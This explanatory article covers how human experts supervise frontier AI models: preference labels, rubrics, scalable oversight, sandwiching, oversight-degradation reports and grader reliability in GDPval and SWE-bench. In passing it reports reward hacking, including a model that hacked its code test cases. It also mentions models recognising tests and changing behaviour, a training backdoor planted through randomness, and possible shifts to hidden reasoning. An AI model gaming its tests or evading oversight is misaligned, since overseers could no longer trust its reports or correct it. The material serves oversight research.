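# Human expert supervision of frontier AI models: how it works and whether it keeps pace

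## What do human experts do when they supervise an AI model, and how could they fall behind?

Expert supervision is the use of specialists' judgments to train, grade or audit an AI model. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists to do this work because an untrained reader cannot grade a differential diagnosis or a merger agreement. A specialist reads the model's output and records a judgment, which the developer uses to change the model or to measure how well it works.

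One recorded judgment is a label. It may be a score, a preference between two answers, or a verdict of right or wrong. A person who produces labels is a rater, expert or not, and a model that does the same job is an AI rater. Specialists also contribute in ways that go beyond single labels. The usual forms are these:

| Form | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a good answer for the model to imitate | A tax lawyer drafts the memo that a client should receive |
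| Preference | Picks the better of two answers | A physician compares two replies to a question about chest pain |
| Score | Rates one answer on a scale | An engineer gives a design review four points out of seven |
| Rubric | Lists weighted criteria for others to apply | A physician awards points for asking about current medication |
| Test | Sets a problem with a checkable answer, or writes code that does the checking | A chemist sets a question whose answer is a single number |
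| Audit | Searches a finished model for faults | A biologist tries to extract dangerous laboratory instructions before release |

Experts can demonstrate to a model only what they can already do. To give a preference, they have to recognise the better of two answers, which they may be able to do even if they couldn't write either one.

### How labels become a reward

The clearest example of how human judgments train a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater marks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives any answer a score, called the reward. Its training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers matches the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, a gap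 of zero means raters are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a gap of one means they prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The original model then writes new answers, which the reward model scores without any person reading them. Each round of training makes the original model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly.

A modest number of labels can improve a model a lot. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have marked every episode by hand. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of building a model, as Leike observed in *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

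Developers can also use the same labels to test the model. They keep some questions out of training, collect expert verdicts on the model's answers to them, and report the share that pass. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, treats raters' judgments as a single signal that can be used for training, evaluation and monitoring. Its test set held 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, each rated accurate or inaccurate by high-quality raters. Such a verdict is a reference answer, which is treated as correct when scoring other answers but may itself be wrong.

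A wrong label in an evaluation distorts the measure of what the model can do, while one used in training changes the model itself. If raters make the same mistake consistently, training rewards answers that match it.

### Why judging is often easier than doing

A specialist can supervise a model only if judging the work is easier than producing it, which is often the case. Leike points out that almost anyone can compare two smartphones, though very few people could build a better one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the standard explanation that producing a good answer means searching a vast space of possible answers, while judging an existing one involves no search.

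Academic peer review gives a rough measure of how much less time it takes to evaluate work than to produce it. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Even so, separate committees reached the same decision to accept or reject 77% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the reviewers' reliability, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them.

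Models show the same asymmetry between checking work and producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators' marks served as the reference. All three judged steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. A model that approved every step would have been right only as often as its steps were correct, so the models must have caught some of their own errors.

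Nutritional supplements are harder to judge than to make. A firm can fill a capsule cheaply, but the buyer needs laboratory equipment to learn what is in it, so poor products often flood the market. A model whose raters cannot tell good advice from bad is in much the same position as the supplement maker, because its reward does not favour better advice. Some expert work is inherently harder to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and would take years to test.

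Deception makes judging even harder. Leike describes a saboteur who plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training. A reviewer who does not know this trick will miss the flaw when reading the training code. If the code is also too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may be quicker than finding what is wrong with it.

Experts can make checking easier by preparing for it in advance. Anyone can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a computer can mark a program in seconds with a thorough set of tests. Wei treats this as the main practical lesson, because developers can also train models on tasks that a machine can check quickly. But *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once someone has written the standard, and that writing it is an act of production with all the usual difficulty. If a physician forgets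 to list a drug interaction in a rubric, the omission carries over to every answer scored with that rubric.

### Work that is too hard and work that is too much

Experts can fall behind a model in ability or in speed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) mentions that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, may operate outside a reviewer's expertise or act faster than a person can review their work. For example, a radiologist might have to grade a model's reading of a scan that no radiologist could confirm, or grade forty thousand readings that any radiologist could confirm but that would take a year to check.

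Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" for both problems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, and much of the work since then uses that definition. Jain and colleagues call this second problem "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest handling a large number of inputs.

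Easing one problem can make the other worse. Hiring more radiologists gets the forty thousand scans checked but doesn't help with the reading that none of them can confirm. A procedure that guides a radiologist through that reading, argument by argument, may take an afternoon per scan. Research has so far focused on the ability problem. *Comprehension Audits* reports that there is no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading developer using the ability-focused methods in production.

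### Three tests of whether supervision keeps up

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists properties that a checker of AI output should have. Its approvals should match the truth, checking an answer should take far less work than producing it, and a model trained against the checker should not be able to earn reward for false claims. Three closely related tests apply to human experts.

A supervisor's accuracy should be compared with the deferral baseline, which is the accuracy anyone can get by accepting the model's verdict every time. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, an AI rater with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people working without its help averaged 75.1%. Letting those people overrule the AI rater on every sentence would have made the labels worse, although the averages don't show whether people could improve on it in selected cases. *READY or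 Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test company AI agents together with their human overseers, cites studies in which teams of a person and a model do not reliably beat their stronger member.

Combining several ratings to improve accuracy can also make each correct label more expensive. The raters in that experiment were members of the public with no special training in checking facts. They produced about 25 ratings an hour, of which about 19 were correct, at 75.1% accuracy. Taking a majority vote of the five or six ratings on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% but reduced the output to fewer than four correct labels an hour. The gain of 5.5 percentage points therefore made each correct label about five times as expensive. The same calculation for specialists would start from a much higher hourly rate of pay.

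The last test is whether the signal still tracks quality when a developer trains a model to satisfy it. Such training does more harm than ordinary noise because it steers the model towards whatever the judge gets wrong. With noise alone, in a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with true quality picks the best of 4,096 candidate answers and gets about half the improvement a perfect judge would. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which optimization against a fixed reward model kept raising the reward while the reference measure of quality peaked and then fell. Raising the reward without doing the task well is called reward hacking, and it also happens outside the laboratory. Leike notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, tended to hack the test cases meant to check its code.

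*Proof-Carrying Cognition* goes further, claiming that human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail under enough optimization pressure. The Gao experiment supports this for a fixed reward model. A panel of experts who can notice a trick and change how they mark might stay reliable for longer, but this would take more of their time.

### Questions of fact and questions of what people want

The deferral baseline makes sense only for questions that have a right answer. For example, a model may answer more accurately than the physician marking it when the question is whether two drugs interact. But whether a patient would give up some months of life for fewer hospital visits depends on what that patient wants, which knowledge of pharmacology can't settle.

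Theoretical work divides along this line. Some formal analyses of debate, a procedure in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, assume that a human is occasionally consulted and that the human's judgment is correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead treats the human as a checker who can make mistakes, so its guarantees depend on how often that happens. Under the first assumption, an expert can fall behind only by making too few judgments, because none of them can be wrong.

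On questions of fact, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) predicts that a model's advantage will come more from facts about the world that people have not learned than from computation. This kind of advantage is harder to supervise. A model that has solved a hard puzzle can give the supervisor its solution to check, but a model that has learned a pattern from a vast medical literature may have no similarly compact evidence to offer.

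Most professional work mixes the two. A reader commenting on Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) compared the situation to drawing up a contract. The business owner knows roughly what the deal should achieve but little about law, and the lawyer has to guess what the owner wants. The commenter expected that an owner who was also a lawyer would end up with a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, and doubted that centuries of practice had produced a good solution to this problem.

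### Sandwiching

Cotra's essay proposed a way to study this gap by experiment. If a model is better than everyone at a task, nobody can grade the results, so Cotra suggested choosing a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, which "sandwiches" it between them. The running example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. It had been trained on more medical text than any clinician could read, along with a great deal of nonsense, and its advice could draw on either.

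Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a full design. People without medical training try to get reliably good advice out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers or retrain it, but they must not consult clinicians or anything clinicians have written. Clinicians examine the result only after the participants are satisfied with it, and compare it with what the model does under careful expert supervision. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the cycle until they can say how often the method fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt without a clinician to check the result, because everyone will be in that position once models surpass the best specialists.

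Researchers often simplify the design. Bowman's team used exam questions with known answers in place of live experts. Their hired participants chatted with an unreliable assistant and outscored both the assistant and their own unaided efforts. Researchers can also turn capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. Users who know what they want from a program but cannot review its code direct a model, and they succeed to the extent that they come close to what expert supervision would have achieved.

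One weakness of sandwiching is that a model could pass by behaving well because it recognises the test, and Cotra conceded that the proposal did little about this. Another is that it needs experts who are still ahead of the model, and they are getting harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models were rapidly passing expert baselines, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. Cotra addressed the worry about running out of experts by arguing that a method that had worked for several groups at different skill levels would have a good chance of working at the next level up. That is a reasonable bet, but no sandwiching experiment can confirm it.

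### How long present oversight may last

AISI has also studied how well people can currently oversee models. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and reviewed the literature. They define oversight as detecting bad behaviour, whether through an audit before release, monitoring during use or an investigation after an incident. They describe this as a weaker notion than scalable oversight, which concerns whether people could reliably train a superhuman system.

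According to AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but rely on properties that may not last. Current models do much of their reasoning in text that an auditor can read, they have a limited ability to game evaluations, and researchers can partly interpret their internal workings. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Some are already visible, such as models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Others are conjecture. For example, the experts disagreed about whether developers will move to designs that reason entirely in hidden internal states, which would deprive auditors of one of their best sources of evidence. Developers do not routinely track many of these properties, so some of the decline in oversight could go unnoticed.

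AISI has since tracked these properties in its own tests of models before release. On December 2, 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

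## How does expert judgment become a training signal?

Instead of training a reward model on experts' preferences, developers can ask experts to write rubrics and have a model, called an automated grader, check every answer against them. The experts' judgment reaches the trained model only through what they wrote down, so a lot depends on how they prepare the rubrics.

### From recruiting an expert to grading a model

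Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, has documented most of the steps. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains how Mercor built a test of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one task, a model has to find the share price implied by a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings per share in the annual accounts, then calculate the company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places.

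The work starts with recruiting, which is done by competing brokers such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and Micro1. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes their workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Screening guards against people who can write a plausible task in a field they don't know well. The 256 experts behind APEX-Agents had a median of 11 years' experience. A long career doesn't prove that someone can write a good test, so some projects add a trial. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that its largest group of physicians studied the guidelines and completed a pilot round before starting formal work.

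Mercor's experts then created the files that the tasks would draw on. Teams took roles such as partner and analyst, with one person playing the customer, and spent 5 to 10 days on a project as if it were real. They sent emails, did research and built spreadsheets, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Basing tasks on these files guards against exam-style questions in which the prompt contains everything the model needs. The task writers also tested their drafts on leading models and revised them, which helps remove tasks that models can already do easily.

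For each task, an expert writes a rubric and a reference answer, in this case a single number. The expert then grades the reference answer against the rubric. If the answer fails a criterion, the rubric may require something that the task did not, or the answer may be wrong.

Rubrics vary widely in length. Those in APEX-Agents average four criteria, all essential. Its banking tasks have about three, because a ratio comes out right only if many earlier steps were right. *BankerToolBench* (2026), another banking test, averages 150 criteria per task, weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). Longer rubrics also cover the intermediate steps, which guards against a polished result that rests on poor work.

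Other experts review the package. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts examined 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight criteria. Their instructions included checking whether the rubric allowed for other valid solutions.

Review does not catch everything. After several rounds of review, Mercor asked experts to do 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, giving each task to someone who had not worked on it. They found a minor problem in the prompt, rubric or supporting data in 10% of these tasks, and the team then applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset. Expert-written rubrics in other published benchmarks have had faults too. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) left out the chemistry section of one benchmark because some criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about numerical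 precision.

Finally, models attempt the tasks and an automated grader marks each criterion as met or not met. For APEX-Agents, the grader produced about 125,000 verdicts. To check that it applied the criteria as their writers intended, experts independently labelled 747 of these cases, and its verdicts matched 98.5% of their labels.

### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models handle health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Zheng and colleagues report that these physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. Each criterion has a point value. *OpenAIs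 HealthBench in Action* (2025) notes that this value can be positive or negative, so an answer can gain points for good advice and lose them for bad advice.

OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which is based on real conversations between clinicians and a version of ChatGPT made for them. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* reports 525 conversations, about a third of which are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The examples were chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's own models, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less fair. The scoring also corrects for length. An answer loses 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and gains at the same rate if it is shorter. Without such a correction, a model could gain points simply by including more in its answers.

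For ClinConsensus, 141 physicians wrote 2,500 cases, spending 8 to 16 hours on each, and independent review took another 2 to 4 hours per case. Every case has 30 unweighted criteria because a pilot showed that most cases needed between 28 and 32. An answer earns no points unless it meets at least 10 of them. Zheng and colleagues wanted the threshold to prevent answers from earning credit for scattered points while missing an important safety check, but an answer can meet 10 criteria and still miss that check.

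They set the threshold by asking other physicians to answer 285 of the cases. Those answers met an average of 10.19 out of 30 criteria. They aren't necessarily bad answers, because rubric writers have hours to think of everything a reply might include, and a physician writing one reply will leave much of it out. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench also did not score highly under the benchmark's own rubrics. Experts can therefore describe a better answer than they usually write, which is one reason to train on their rubrics as well as their answers.

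### A worked example

The usual formula adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive points:

**score = points earned ÷ maximum positive points**

Suppose someone writes, "I suddenly have the worst headache of my life. Can I sleep it off?" A physician writes a rubric with four criteria describing desirable behavior and one describing harmful behavior, and the model in training produces four answers.

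| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care now | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions bleeding around the brain as a possible cause | +4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Asks about neck stiffness, weakness or blood thinners | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
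| **Points earned** | **20 available** | **17** | **10** | **2** | **−5** |
| **Score** | | **0.85** | **0.50** | **0.10** | **−0.25** |

Answer C meets three of the four desirable criteria but could get someone killed. Without the negative criterion, it would have scored 0.50, the same as answer B. The divisor is 20, the best possible total, and excludes the negative criterion because avoiding harm earns no points. If the physician also subtracted that criterion's 8 points from the divisor, answer A would score 17 out of 12.

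The weights matter just as much. With a penalty of 2 points, answer C would score 0.40, and a model could learn that dangerous advice lowers its score only a little as long as the explanation is good.

### The training update

A common method for training the model on these scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. In the headache example, the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so answers A to D get values of +1.33, +0.48, −0.48 and −1.33. Training then reinforces A and B and discourages C and D.

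The update applies the same value to every word of an answer. Answer A contains no question about blood thinners, but training reinforces all of it, including its omissions and anything the rubric doesn't cover.

Partial credit matters because if only a perfect answer counted as a pass, all four answers would score zero and the model would learn nothing from this question. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model that succeeds 10% of the time will get the same result on all eight of its attempts in 43% of cases, almost always because every attempt failed. In their own training runs, pass-or-fail scoring produced differing rewards in only 6.5% of groups of attempts. A more finely graded reward, part of which came from an expert rubric, raised this to 44%.

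They also used two standard safeguards. One limits how far a single update can move the model. The other penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, so it doesn't end up writing strange text that happens to satisfy the rubric.

### What rubrics do for the models

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Rubrics as Rewards* whether rubrics work as rewards as well as tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions with rubrics written by a larger model. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the same model trained on a grader's simple rating from 1 to 10. A parallel experiment in science improved scores on a multiple-choice test by up to 7%, which is reassuring because that test did not use rubrics.

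In a further experiment they trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which have physicians' rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert-written answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A grader's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A grader's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
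| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating the experts' answers worked worst, which fits with how few criteria such answers tend to meet. More surprisingly, model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, as long as the model had a reference answer to work from. Knowledge from outside the model still seemed to help, but it could come from a reference answer instead of a rubric.

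GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so some of the gains may reflect that grader's biases. The most successful method showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, instead of using the formula above. Removing the criteria about harmful mistakes from model-written rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, and that predicting them may take human experience.

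Later work found weaker results for model-written rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, for example because the worse one is longer or better formatted. Seven models judged each pair once with their own rubrics and once with rubrics written by people. They agreed with the human preference 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and 73% to 85% with the human ones. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap.

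These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models in RubricBench wrote their rubrics from the question alone, while the best model-written rubrics in the earlier experiment drew on reference answers. RubricBench's pairs were also selected to be misleading, and a rubric that fails on them can still be useful for ordinary training. Tkachenko and colleagues' results support this. Their automatically written rubrics produced rankings that matched those from the experts' rubrics only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order. Training on the automatically written rubrics still raised a small model's HealthBench score by about a fifth.

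A rough standard is enough to correct the many obvious faults of small models, but it may not be enough for the most advanced models, whose remaining faults are subtler. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed the fine-grained clinical criteria. Neither training experiment tested a frontier model, so the case for paying physicians to write rubrics for frontier models rests on indirect evidence like this.

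The companies that sell expert data make a stronger case for it. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, January 2026) reports that training GLM 4.6, an open model, on 874 of Mercor's expert tasks nearly doubled its pass rate on APEX-Agents and tripled it in corporate law. None of the training tasks appeared in the test.

The seller produced this result itself, on a test it designed. The model's pass rate started at only 3.8%, so even after nearly doubling it was far below the 24% that the best model had achieved on the same test. Mercor reported no comparison with tasks written by a model or by non-experts, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this type of task rather than from the experts' knowledge. The result does suggest that hundreds of examples can be enough to make a difference, but each example takes far more work than a single label because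 it includes a rubric and a set of project files.

### Writing the standard once

Rubrics are attractive because experts do the work once and developers can reuse it indefinitely. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard used one to train a model that rewrites users' questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained what made some better than others. The team turned these explanations into four criteria and checked the resulting scores against expert grades they had held back. They then trained the model on 79,000 questions with eight attempts at each, so about 100 expert judgments guided more than 600,000 scores. The trained model found the right documents up to 6% more often than one trained with pass-or-fail rewards, although the test used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones.

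The drawback is that the expert no longer sees the answers. A physician who reads an unusual reply can recognise that it is right, or that it is dangerous in a new way, but a grader with a fixed list can check only what is on the list.

Good answers can therefore lose points. One RubricBench instruction asks for code that converts every possible SQL database query into another system's format, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to state this. The model-written rubric listed programming tools and design patterns, so it failed an honest answer that handled only some queries and passed a misleading one that claimed to handle them all. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that fixed rubrics often penalize answers that use a different period, scope or set of assumptions, even though an analyst might have good reasons for the choice.

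Precise criteria make this worse. One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' training data, for a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, awards 5 of its 22 positive points for recommending about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours. A doctor who preferred to start with a smaller dose and test again would lose those points, even if their reasoning was sound.

A rubric can also make the opposite error and take no points off a bad answer. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client who asks whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies for a large tax break, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. In five attempts, OpenAI's Astra never mentioned the deadline, and Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time. A rubric can separate the two only if the tax expert who wrote it thought of the deadline, which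 the client had not asked about.

Developers can reduce these problems by revising the rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues automate this by having one model write an answer that satisfies every criterion, asking a second model what the answer still lacks, and turning the reply into new criteria. This finds omissions that a model can notice, but they still recommend that experts always review the result. Experts will have to repeat that review as models improve, because they often write criteria with current models' mistakes in mind.

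### When a model writes the expert's work

Many teams now openly let models draft what experts used to write. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of PowerPoint skills, two models drafted the rubrics and six people revised them over two rounds, which took about 150 hours. Most drafts needed correcting. *RUBAS* (2026), which used rubrics to train safer agents, found that model-written rubrics were generally stricter after people revised them.

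This is fine as long as the developer knows who wrote what. But an expert can paste a model's draft into the form and submit it as their own work. This is tempting because the work can pay well and is often tedious. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot for teachers, in which the team's experts complained of fatigue from repetitive tasks. The developers made up for the shortage of expert examples with data augmentation, which expands a small set of examples into a larger one.

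There is little public evidence on how often paid specialists secretly submit AI-written work. Ordinary review is a poor way to find out, because reviewers check whether the work is correct, and AI-written work may well be.

Model-written rubrics make expert data less independent. Developers pay experts for knowledge that the model lacks, and model-written rubrics tend to leave that knowledge out. In RubricBench, five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that people had written. If a lawyer submits a model-written rubric as their own, training rewards the model for meeting another model's criteria for good legal work, and the developer has no reason to suspect it. Gunjal and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the loss. Model-written rubrics led to a score of 35.9% when they drew on reference answers and 32.0% when they did not.

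Adding reviewers helps only if they work independently. When the author and the reviewers all consult the same model, they are likely to miss the same things, so a rubric approved by three people may reflect little more than one model's output.

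## How reliable are expert judgments on tasks at the models' level?

Researchers check experts' reliability either by giving the same work to several experts and counting how often their verdicts match, or by rechecking existing reference answers and counting how many were wrong. When two experts contradict each other on a question of fact, at least one of them is wrong, but matching verdicts don't prove that anyone is right, because experts who learned from the same textbook can share its mistakes.

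### How often professionals agree

The broadest evidence on agreement comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take about seven hours each on average. In one example from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment that meets World Health Organization standards.

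OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had other professionals from the same occupations grade the results. Each grader received the request, its reference files and at least two pieces of work, and ranked the work without being told whether a model or a person had produced each piece. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess the source, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

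A verdict counts as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is one minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two graders picking a winner at random would average 50%. Agreement averaged 71% between human graders and 66% between a human grader and OpenAI's automated grader.

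A simple model gives an idea of what 71% means. Suppose that one piece of work really is better, nobody calls a tie, and each grader independently picks the better piece with probability p. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

**p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, so p ≈ 0.82**

On these assumptions, a single grader is wrong more than one time in six, and the majority of three graders is right about 92% of the time. Real graders will gain less from a majority vote, because they tend to make some of the same mistakes. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's, and lower for the strong models that developers most need to judge.

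OpenAI also asked new experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In 23% of their ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better after all. In about 29%, they considered it bad or catastrophic, and in the remaining half or so, they considered it acceptable but weaker. A paired comparison counts all of these as the same loss, whether the model left out a helpful detail or gave the wrong diagnosis.

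Comparing pieces of professional work took graders more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes when they were seeing a task for the first time. A professional took 404 minutes to do the task, so judging it for the first time took about a quarter as long as doing it. By Leike's estimates, judging a conference paper takes about 1% as long as producing it.

Graders may also respond to how the work looks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain-text tasks and 48% on PowerPoint presentations, and suggests that formatting influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, which could explain some of the gap.

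They also tried a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, especially its layout. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would object to black squares too, so graders are right to give some weight to formatting, but doing so becomes a problem when a well-formatted report contains a wrong number. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what OpenAI does to make graders judge work as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features.

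Models' scores have risen quickly. In the original 2025 tests, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, including 14 percentage points from ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three developers have released newer models since.

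Scores this high are hard to interpret. If graders pick the better work 82% of the time, a model whose work is always better will win only 82% of comparisons. Graders should find the choice easier as the gap in quality widens, so the highest possible score is probably above 82%. Even so, a model that is slightly better than professionals and one that is much better could get similar scores.

### Three engineers per problem

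These disagreements can also arise in software. A computer can run tests to check whether a solution works, but people write those tests, and experts have to decide whether they are fair.

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature that a developer has already dealt with. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies the tests that came with the original fix, which it is not shown, and doesn't break anything else.

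Some of the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, rejected correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, three working independently on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The new set became a standard measure of coding ability that developers reported whenever they released a leading model.

OpenAI then audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws, even though three engineers had already vetted each one.

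In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it had no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a fix for three faults. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

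The engineers who vetted the problems in 2024 could have read the same descriptions and tests and still missed these flaws. A reviewer has to imagine correct solutions that nobody has written yet to see that a test is unfair. The later auditors had an advantage because they could focus on the problems o3 had repeatedly failed.

The flaws put a limit on the scores. 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems. If an honest solution cannot pass any of these, and all the other problems are sound, the highest honest score is:

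**(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%**

The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That left almost a fifth of the problems unsolved, but perhaps only 13 or 14 of those could be solved legitimately.

This calculation assumes that models solve the problems from the description alone, but some had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added it. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

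Memorised solutions make scores hard to compare with the 83.6% limit. A model can exceed the limit by remembering what the unfair tests require, and one that scores below it can look closer to the limit than it is. A model that scores 80.9% without using memory has solved about 97% of the 418 sound problems. If it instead solved 31 of the flawed problems from memory, the same score means that it solved only about 89% of the sound ones, and memory may have helped with some of those too.

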